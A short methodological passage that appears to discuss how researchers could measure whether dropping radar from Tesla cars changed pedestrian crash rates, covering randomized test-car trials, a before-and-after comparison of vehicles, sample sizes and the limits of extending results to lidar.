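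A second design would use test cars with trained safety drivers. Each car would carry all the sensors. Each day, software would randomly select either the camera-only system or the full one, and the driver wouldn't know which was running. This would balance weather, streets and lighting between the two systems, so the company could compare how often drivers braked for pedestrians. Drivers sometimes intervene unnecessarily, so engineers would have to check in simulation whether each intervention had prevented a collision.

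Researchers could estimate the effect of Tesla's 2021 removal of radar by comparing pedestrian crashes in cars of the same model built shortly before and after the change. They could use insurance claims or police reports instead of Tesla's own collision counts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% difference, they would need about 350 crashes in one group and 280 in the other. The comparison would be valid only for the period when the older cars still used their radar, because Tesla later switched its software to cameras alone. The internal tests that NHTSA has requested from Tesla might show the effect more directly.

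A result from those cars would apply only to their older radar, not to lidar or imaging radar. To test lidar in the same way, researchers would need a model sold both with and without lidar, in which the lidar was used for automatic braking. They would also have to account for where and when each group drove, since people who pay extra for lidar may drive differently from those who don't.
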